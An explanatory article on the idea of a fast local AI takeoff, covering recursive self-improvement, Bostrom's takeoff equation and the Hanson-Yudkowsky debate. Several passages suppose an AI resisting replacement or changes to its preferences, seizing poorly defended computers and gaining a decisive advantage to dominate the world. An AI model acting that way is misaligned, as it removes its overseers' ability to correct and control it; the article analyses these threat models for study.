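# Fast local takeoff: how the expectation shaped early AI strategy, why it weakened, and what has returned

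## What does a fast local takeoff mean?

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast local takeoff lasts hours to months and happens inside one project, which pulls far ahead of every other company and government. From about 2008 to 2014, most of the few people who wrote at length about the dangers of AI expected something like this. It shaped their advice about what the winning project should do with its machine and how many attempts at a safe design to expect. The expectation weakened after 2018, when critics made a detailed case for gradual progress and machine learning advanced differently from how the early writers had pictured. Parts of it have returned now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

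### From human level to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at almost all of that work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) says a takeoff begins when a machine matches the intellectual ability of a representative adult in a developed country who has the usual reference sources and technical aids. He fixed that baseline to the year 2014 so that later gains in human ability would not shift it. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is intellectual ability vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. That is a much higher bar than beating the best individual experts, so a forecaster who ends the takeoff at the lower bar will report a shorter one from the same events.

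Most early writers expected a machine to cross this range through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Bostrom thinks he may have been the first to set out its essentials. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

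Bostrom's version can start with a less capable system. A "seed AI" might be worse than people at most things, as long as it was good at programming and AI research. At first it would improve by trial and error and with its programmers' help. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to design new algorithms for itself. At some point it might pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

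The crossover matters because recursion on its own is common and mostly harmless. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 discussion post for people reading Bostrom's book together, gives Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent quicker to use, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak for anyone to notice. For an explosion, AI must do most of the work on the next AI, and each round of work must produce enough improvement to keep the process going.

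Takeoff speed also depends on how much the loop of AI improving AI has to include. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a fast and a slow view, both of which involve this loop. On the fast view, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone is enough to produce vastly superhuman systems within months, which is usually called a software intelligence explosion. On the slow view, the loop must also include physical production across everything that AI depends on, so it takes years.

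When a takeoff will begin is a separate question. Bostrom noted that one can believe AGI is a very long way off and still expect a very quick climb from there to superintelligence. The opposite combination seems common today. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon, within ten years or even five, but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly.

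### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was the leading advocate of the fast local view. He called such a takeoff "FOOM", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His best-known opponent on takeoff was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two debated the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. MIRI made their exchange into a book in 2013, and there is a guide to the debate on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky later founded.

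The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with a post by Hanson, dated 12 November 2008, about companies that use tools to make tools. Hanson granted that the tools in a set can sometimes improve one another unusually quickly, but added that such spurts usually end soon. He doubted that such self-reinforcing improvement would run away, especially inside one firm.

Bostrom was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger public. The circle of people involved was small, and in the acknowledgments Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky and Hanson for discussions, along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI the following year. He also thanks Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Christiano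 was at OpenAI in February 2018 when he published the essay that reopened the question, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center.

### Three questions in one word

People have used "takeoff speed" to cover three questions at once: how long the takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps above its earlier trend, and whether one project or many carry it. LessWrong's reference entry, *AI takeoff*, describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability that takes minutes, days or months. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, began by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he labelled fast, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Both descriptions combine duration, continuity and locality, but the three can vary separately, and the evidence since then has been different for each.

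On duration, Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes according to how much people could do while one was under way.

| Bostrom's class | How long it lasts | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond carrying out plans they had already made |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, with no time to build new ones |
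| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try approaches in sequence, train experts, negotiate and enforce treaties |

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. The boundaries between the classes are imprecise. A takeoff lasting weeks falls between fast and moderate in this scheme, but a chapter later, when he discusses competition between projects, he counts it as fast.

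The meaning of "slow" later changed. In 2018 Christiano defended a slow takeoff, by which he meant a transition of years in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Bostrom would have called that moderate, along with the slow view that Cotra describes, in which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable "within a matter of years". The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff in which the economy might grow by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further, which is fast by historical standards. Someone comparing a text from 2014 with one from 2020 can easily see a disagreement where there is none, because a three-year takeoff is moderate in the first and slow in the second.

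For strategy, the useful distinction between fast and slow is whether institutions can respond during the takeoff. A takeoff that lasts hours to months is fast by that test. A slow takeoff, as the term has been used since 2018, lasts several years, during which weaker AI has already transformed the world.

The length of a takeoff also depends on when you start counting. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder sort of AGI in mind. Counting from that earlier point makes the takeoff longer, even if they expect superintelligence in the same year as everyone else.

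### Smooth, sudden, shared or solitary

Progress is continuous if it has no large jumps above the earlier trend. A natural measure of a jump is how many years it would have taken to get as far at the old rate. If a new system does what forecasters had not expected for another twenty years, that is a large discontinuity, whatever happens next.

A continuous takeoff can still be over very quickly. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes half as long as the one before, and the latest took six months. The next would take three months and the one after that six weeks. If the pattern held, all the remaining doublings would fit within six months, though none would break from the accelerating trend. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still dangerous to ski down. The essay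 discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

A smooth takeoff may be faster than a sudden one. The LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that if AI improves smoothly, each generation is already helping to build the next, whereas a sudden takeoff implies that nobody made serious use of AI in AI development until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, and claims only that smooth takeoffs would be faster on average. But that is enough to make "slow" a bad synonym for "continuous".

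The standard picture of a takeoff that is both fast and discontinuous involves a missing piece. Bostrom imagined that attempts to build AGI might fail almost completely until someone added the last critical component, and that the system could then start to improve itself in earnest. In that case there would be hardly any warning in the years before, because the earlier systems could do little.

Whether a development counts as a jump depends on what one measures. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. He said that an almost critical reactor had existed one hour earlier. The useful output jumped even though the physics and engineering were continuous. Someone who says that AI progress is continuous therefore needs to specify which quantity they mean, such as test scores, economic value, or the power to do something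 that nobody can undo.

The remaining question is locality, which Bostrom covered in a separate chapter as distinct from speed but related to it. If a takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. Several projects will go through takeoff at the same time if it lasts decades.

A takeoff of moderate speed can still be local, with one project leaving the rest behind. Bostrom describes two projects that start six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, because progress speeds up towards the end.

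A takeoff can also be fast without being local, and Hanson's work on economic growth gives the clearest case. According to estimates that Bostrom reports, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 909 years in farming societies, and it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial era. After one more shift of similar size, it would double about every two weeks. The whole economy could grow that fast without any firm or country being ahead of the others. On a smaller scale, three AI companies might automate their research within a few weeks of one another and all reach superintelligence the same autumn.

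### What was supposed to follow

Early writers who drew these distinctions cared about them because much of their strategy depended on them. If one project completes its takeoff before anyone else has begun, it gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to let it dominate the world. Other projects would still be developing the same technology, perhaps with less care, so the winner should use its lead for a pivotal act. This is a deliberate use of powerful AI that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's chances, usually by removing the danger from those other projects. The AI would also have to be safe the first time anyone ran it at full strength. Bostrom wrote in his preface that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that it looked as if "we will only get one chance".

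Many people still think this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a common view that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or alignment succeeds and AI then solves the remaining problems. The paper rejects this view as too narrow.

The steps of the argument rest on different assumptions. A decisive advantage depends more on locality than on speed. In the example of two projects six months apart, a takeoff lasting a whole year was enough to produce one. A pivotal act requires a single actor and a period when rivals cannot yet interfere. The claim that there is only one chance at alignment depends far more on whether progress is continuous, because it assumes that weaker systems will not fail first in ways that people survive and can learn from. Proof that AI progress is smooth would therefore cast doubt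 on that last claim, but it would not settle whether one project could still pull far ahead.

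## Why did early writers expect AI to improve so fast?

The early arguments for speed grew out of a paragraph about machines that design better machines in I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine." Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper as the source of that concept. Good opened the paper by writing that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

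Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to expect each improvement to be large. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and later machines add 5 points, then 2.5, and so on, every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

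*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) addressed this gap by asking how much extra thinking ability an AI gets back when it uses its thinking ability to improve itself. It used a nuclear reactor to show why the answer matters. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. The first self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

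So growth depends on both the return from each cycle and the length of the cycle. Yudkowsky expected an AI's cycles to be short, because it could rewrite its own software or move onto existing computers without waiting for a new chip factory. He reasoned as an investor would. Earning 0.1 percent every hour and reinvesting it multiplies the money more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold over the same year.

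Yudkowsky also described the opposite case, which he called an intelligence fizzle. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work. A thousand units of work would then return about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those would raise the next return by less than 0.01. Yudkowsky wrote that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only logarithmically more than one. He also described a case between the fizzle and the explosion, in which the whole economy speeds up steadily, and attributed this view to Hanson.

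### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the question into a formula in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. In symbols:

dI/dt = O / R

*Superintelligence 6* points out that the formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress. It yields a prediction only when combined with a claim about how effort and recalcitrance will change.

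Bostrom's claim about O was that it would rise steeply. A project that starts to look promising attracts people and money. After the crossover, most of the work comes from the AI itself, and a smarter AI does more of it. The simplest way to write this is to let the AI's intelligence be the effort, so that O = I and

dI/dt = I / R

In this example, the AI starts at I = 1 and R starts at 12 months. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every 8.3 months. If each improvement makes the next one easier, so that R = 12/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I²/12. Then 1/I starts at 1 and falls by one twelfth every month, so it reaches zero after 12 months, when I becomes infinite. (In general, with R = k/I and a starting level I₀, this happens at time k/I₀.) If improvements instead get harder in proportion to the system's intelligence, so that R = 12 × I, the two I's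 cancel and intelligence rises by one twelfth of its starting level every month.

| Month | R constant | R falls as 12/I | R rises as 12 × I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.7 | No finite value | 2 |
| 24 | 7.4 | – | 3 |

All three systems start out improving at the same rate, and in all three the AI does all the work. Someone watching them for the first few months would have trouble telling them apart. The middle column shows growth that keeps accelerating until it runs into some limit that the equation leaves out, since no real machine reaches infinity.

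The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how large R is and how it changes. Bostrom thought that rising optimization power could produce a fast or moderate takeoff by itself, and that recalcitrance would probably fall too. The first claim already depends on an assumption about the size of R. If R is constant, self-improvement produces exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.7 times R. If R is 12 years rather than 12 months, an AI that does all its own research still needs more than eight years to double.

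Some early readers were unconvinced. In *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's organiser set out the argument as a chain of premises and said she did not think it held. A commenter there doubted the point about new people and money, which would apply to nine men in a basement, who can easily become ninety, but hardly to a government programme that already employs everyone it can use. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom says very little about what intelligence is. Without a scale for intelligence, "R is constant" has no definite meaning, because the same history can look linear on one measure and exponential on another.

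### What past progress suggested about recalcitrance

Computing was the most obvious place to look for evidence. Under Moore's law, computer power had doubled about every eighteen months, while the human engineers behind it thought no faster in 2010 than in 1970. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the engineers ran on the computers. The first doubling would take eighteen months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 36 months.

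This is the explosive column of the table. If constant effort produces a constant percentage gain, a month of work produces a larger absolute gain as computers get faster, which is what it means for R to fall as 1/I.

But the effort behind Moore's law also grew. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the chip maker Intel spent exponentially more money and researcher-hours on each generation of chips, so R depends on how fast results grow compared with effort. If results double faster than effort, R is falling and the loop still explodes once machines supply the effort. If both double at the same pace, R is constant and growth is only exponential. If effort has to double twice as fast as results, R rises in proportion to I, and a self-improving machine would progress only linearly.

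Yudkowsky believed that chips belonged to the first case. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* cites contrary evidence from Nagy and colleagues (2013), who found that production doubled faster than costs halved in a range of industries with exponentially falling costs. Production is only a rough stand-in for research effort, and an industry's costs also fall because of progress elsewhere, so the paper calls the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous. Researchers have since estimated these rates for AI itself.

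Evidence from other fields was mixed too. In chess, exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in playing strength, which fits the fizzle. Better algorithms improved play much more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 using 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 using 2.4 billion. Returns in science as a whole looked worse. The number of papers grew exponentially, but Yudkowsky suspected that in many fields the amount of progress per year had stayed about the same.

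He concluded that no single law governs returns on intellectual effort, and that nobody should pick a favourite curve from history and project it onto AI. A curve measured while humans did all the research might not hold once AI does it. This is a fair objection to extrapolating a slow trend, but it applies equally to the 36-month figure. Yudkowsky came to agree that the Moore's law version of the argument mattered little in practice, because he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. His confidence in a fast takeoff rested mainly on other grounds.

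### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky began his 2013 defense of a fast takeoff with human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. The second step took less time than the first, but it should have taken far longer if every improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last. *Intelligence Explosion*, a website with a popular version of the argument, adds that early humans shared 99 percent of their coding DNA with chimpanzees, so an observer might have expected their brains to make only a modest difference.

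The size of the brain was another clue. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better design made additional brain tissue more worth having. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may spend more on it because each unit of light costs less.

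Natural selection produced these gains at what Yudkowsky took to be a fairly steady pace, and the brains it produced took no part in designing their successors. An AI would use each gain to look for the next. In Bostrom's terms, steady progress under steady pressure means that R is constant, and with a constant R, an AI in charge of its own improvement would progress exponentially instead of linearly. The fossil record would support faster-than-exponential growth only if it showed faster-than-linear progress, and Yudkowsky thought it showed linear progress or somewhat better.

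The argument assumes that selection pressure on hominid brains was steady. A commenter in *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*, a LessWrong thread that revisited the 2008 debate, singled out this assumption. If hominids increasingly competed by their wits, selection on brains would have grown stronger, and gains might have stayed steady even as further improvement became harder. By 2013 Yudkowsky thought this selection had almost certainly intensified.

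Yudkowsky's reply drew on population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the species, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 768 generations. With an advantage a tenth as large, the chance drops to 0.6 percent and the spread takes more than 7,000 generations. So if the benefits of brain mutations had shrunk steeply, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. The argument is strong, but it limits only how much the reproductive benefit could have shrunk, and the intellectual benefit may have shrunk more. He acknowledged that if everyone wants the cleverest available mate, a trivial gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring.

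The argument also depends on how much the brain changes achieved on their own. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but people also have language, writing and a population of billions. Perhaps the decisive change was the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, a threshold that a species crosses only once. An AI that starts with all of human culture could not cross it again. Yudkowsky answered that humans, as such a young species, might be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold, and that AIs able to copy skills directly from one another would be much further across. He admitted that raw growth records could hardly settle the matter. His answer shows that further large gains are possible, but that is not enough to support the argument.

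The argument also assumes that the steps towards intelligence that were relatively hard for evolution are relatively hard for engineers. Human engineers can plan ahead, and they easily build things that evolution almost never finds, such as freely rotating wheels. Yudkowsky inferred that each step towards intelligence should be easier for them than it was for natural selection. But some steps might become much easier than others. If engineers found everything up to *Homo erectus* vastly easier than evolution did, and the remaining steps only slightly easier, the remaining steps could take them as long as the earlier ones. Yudkowsky judged this improbable because there was no evidence of such an irregularity. Christiano's 2018 reply disputed another premise, about what evolution had been selecting for.

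### The village idiot and Einstein

In a chapter drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that most people misjudge AI progress because they think of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein. He wrote that this whole range fits into "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". An AI that improved at a constant pace would therefore look stupid for a long time as it passed the mouse and the chimpanzee, and would then pass the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession.

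There is a good biological reason to think that the dot representing the range of human intelligence is small. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection could hardly build further adaptations that depend on it. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else, with minor variations. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice the average, but he didn't need a brain even twice the normal size.

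This argument rests on an unstated premise that small differences in brain design correspond to small amounts of engineering work. That is doubtful, because von Neumann could do far more than his neighbours even though his brain was anatomically very similar to theirs. If AI developers advance by making systems do harder and harder tasks, the gap in ability may be the one that matters to them, and AI could take many years to cross the human range.

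The picture also works only if an AI has a single position on the scale. A chess program doesn't, since it beats every human at chess but does worse than a mouse at nearly everything else. A system with uneven abilities would enter the human range at different times for different skills. Even if an AI passed through that range quickly, its later progress could be fast or slow. Yudkowsky argued that it would stay fast because he knew of no reason why building minds should get sharply harder just past the human level, as it would have to for an AI to stop there.

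### Spare hardware and unread books

An overhang is a stock of some resource that already exists when a new system becomes able to use it. Bostrom's best-known example was hardware. If the software for AGI is developed last, the world will already have far more computing power than the first system needs, and the system can spread onto it at once. In his equation, recalcitrance is very low while the system spreads.

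Yudkowsky's version was more alarming. He compared computers to the uranium bricks in the Chicago reactor, where adding more identical bricks pushed k above one. Someone with an AI that could improve itself a little might get excited about the early results and run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware would make every later software improvement more valuable, so self-improvement that had been dying out could begin to grow.

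He also doubted that matching humanity's research effort would take much hardware. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend only part of their time on the hard parts of their problems, where they often repeat one another's work. Given these inefficiencies, he suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing to compete with all of civilisation on a given research problem. Computers might also think much faster than people. He calculated that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in under 21 hours. He also addressed the objection that such a mind would gain less if it had to wait for experiments or new machinery.

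Even people who doubted recursive self-improvement could accept the hardware argument. A commenter in *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* wrote that intelligence might have diminishing returns and still "explode in terms of pervasiveness and power", because so many processors were already available.

The argument works only if the first capable system is small compared with the hardware available. A developer who needs an enormous computer to reach AGI has already used up much of the overhang. Yudkowsky could not rule this out. He replied that a system with bad algorithms and a huge computer has more to gain from better algorithms, so the explosion could still come through software. That may be right, but it gives up the claim about hardware and relies on the one about algorithms.

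Bostrom added a content overhang, the huge store of human knowledge that already exists in readable form. An AI that learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb what people had taken centuries to write down. The unstated condition is that the AI reaches roughly human understanding before it has read very much. If it has to read most of what people have written to get to that level, no store of unread books is left to speed up the next stage. The commenter who mentioned the nine men in a basement thought that both overhangs had probably been used up already, and that in any case they were one-off gains that could raise a system's level sharply but not keep it improving.

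### A few missing insights

A takeoff could also be fast because researchers are closer to success than they appear. Bostrom described a case in which nearly everything fails until someone adds the last critical component. Yudkowsky imagined that a takeoff might begin with a basic breakthrough that lets an AI understand and redesign more of its own thinking. His 2006 draft recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of power from splitting atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the Chicago reactor. A reactor produces little until each fission causes, on average, at least one more, so its low output is a poor guide to how much work remains.

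This could produce a sudden takeoff only if general intelligence rests on a small number of ideas, most of which are nearly useless without the rest. If partial versions are useful, companies will build and sell them, and much of the effect will be felt before the last idea arrives. Any insight still missing would then add only an ordinary-sized improvement. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had much direct evidence for either condition, since no one had built a general intelligence.

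Yudkowsky tried to estimate how capable an AI must be before an intelligence explosion can start. Good had assumed a machine that far surpasses every human at everything, which Yudkowsky considered much more than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of computer science, through an immense number of variations. An AI might therefore succeed with less insight than a human programmer if it made far more attempts. His median guess was a system well above the automatic program-improvers of 2013 and well below a sped-up von Neumann. Researchers were constantly trying new combinations of cleverness and computing power, and none had set off an explosion, so he put the chance that the next such advance would do so at much less than 50 percent. He thought it much more likely that one of them would at some point in the coming decades.

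## Why did they expect one project to pull away from the rest?

None of these arguments for speed implies that a single project will do all the improving. Yudkowsky claimed that separately in late 2008, when he predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. By "local" he meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around. Hanson mainly disputed that the increase would be local. He agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that the world economy might then shift to much faster growth within a few years.

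*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts, includes an early attempt to put numbers on the dispute. Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

### The UberTool company

Hanson opened the debate with a post about toolmaking companies, in which he asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in secret, selling a few minor patents and keeping everything important for its own developers. Once its costs were low enough, it would expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan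 had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should find a small team with a self-improving AI more convincing.

Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even visiting the future and seeing the finished tools would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

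Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his feedback loop was too weak. He wrote that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more. Engelbart's team got better software, but the brains designing it stayed the same, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the designing. This reasonably explains Engelbart's failure, but it doesn't show that one AI could find thousands of small insights by itself, unless it could already do the work of the whole community.

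### Leaks and small improvements

Hanson's main evidence came from economic history. Farming and industry each brought much faster growth, and those who started early gained a great deal. But others could learn from them, which kept their leads fairly small. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, dominated much of the world for a time, but other countries industrialised too. Humans gained a far larger lead over other animals, which Hanson put down to the fact that innovations are extremely hard to pass between species. Companies can learn from each other much more easily, for example by hiring a rival's engineers.

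He listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Leaks and shared standards narrow it, and so does trade, because a winner that buys its inputs from other firms makes them richer too. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these and added others, such as whether the winner can keep a resource from everyone else. An AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet can then defend them against other AIs, whereas many firms can use the same good design. The two disagreed mainly about which factors would matter most for AI.

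Hanson's answer depended on distinguishing a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small, modular ones. He imagined a large community of AI developers who had real customers, followed common standards and shared content. If AI improved mainly by accumulating content, he thought the whole industry might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to see one project getting vastly ahead.

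To get that far ahead, a project would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Hanson considered twenty, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping the project find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, which he thought was still nowhere near enough to take over the world. He saw AI research as endless variations on a few recycled ideas about architecture, in systems that had far too little content.

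### Copies of human brains

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be whole-brain emulations, computer simulations made by scanning a particular person's brain. He guessed from technological trends that they would take two to six decades, and thought they would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. He reasoned that once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and that the first success would attract enormous investment. Since he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

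Even that lead might not last, because the first team to make a working emulation might not be the first to sell one, and another team might be the first to make them cheap. Hanson expected the whole economy to settle into a faster growth rate, as it had after farming and industry began.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, objected that emulations could make a takeoff more local. A government with a large share of the world's computers could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies at a thousand times human speed. It could test the copies for loyalty and restore them from saved versions if their values drifted. Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects were unlikely to choose fanatically loyal people, and that even twins fight. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to a private firm. His scenario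 was a serious problem for Hanson's forecast because the leading project gets ahead through the number and discipline of its copies, without any leap in the design of minds.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. This weakens his account of which technology would come first. It has less effect on his argument about leaks and content, because he also applied that argument to hand-coded AI.

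### Why improvements might stay inside one AI

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Each then stores what it learns about apples in its own internal language, even if both started with the same code. Trading is much harder if their architectures also differ. Yudkowsky noted that in 2008 nobody building a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge to plug in. Developers could get raw data, but their programs had to learn from it themselves.

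He thought improvements to an AI's own code would be just as hard to pass on, so the AI that made them would keep the benefits. A few general insights might be worth selling, but an AI that could understand and use them could already do AI research, and he expected a takeoff to have started somewhere by then.

Hanson answered that almost every new technology begins in a confusing variety of forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and later settles on standards. Researchers with grand visions had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers had plenty. Both men had a point, so much depended on whether the takeoff came before or after the field settled on common designs. Yudkowsky's argument also left out a simpler way for improvements to spread. Without any trade between AIs, human developers can read about a rival's method and build it into their own system,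 as long as they can keep up.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky also predicted that self-improvement would either stall or accelerate sharply, because a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. If he was right, the first project to cross the threshold for rapid self-improvement would be compounding its gains while its rivals were still below it. A commenter on the post disputed this sharp division, arguing that compound growth can happen at any rate and that no natural line separates slow from fast.

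The spare hardware that Yudkowsky expected to speed up a takeoff could also help a leader pull away. An AI might calculate that its planned improvements would take fifty years, then take over, or legally rent, ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years.

He thought this computing power would be worth more inside one mind than spread across many. A thousand scientists might together have read every paper in a field, but they would have to share what they learned in words, while one enormous mind could connect the contents directly. Evolution offered some support, since four chimpanzees have about as much brain between them as one human but cannot do what a human can. This comparison shows that dividing the same amount of brain among several minds can lose a lot of ability, but it doesn't explain why only one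 project would have a large mind.

### Where they talked past each other

Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word "content" differently, which obscured part of the argument. Hanson pointed out that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and he counted this as content. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in knowledge of this kind, such as a tendency to look for causes, but called it architecture. They still disagreed about how much built-in knowledge an AI needs. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could learn the rest from a small group of teachers and, later, a huge pool of electronic data. Hanson thought it would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knew.

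Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI must improve to take over. Hanson measured its total capacity to do things, roughly as one would measure economic output. Since the AI would start out weaker than one person and end up stronger than billions, he guessed that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that after the critical point it might need only two to six to develop advanced nanotechnology, which would take it the rest of the way. Hanson's twenty insights would supply six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. Hanson considered that far too little, but it was enough by Yudkowsky's measure, provided that nanotechnology was as powerful and as easy to develop as Yudkowsky expected.

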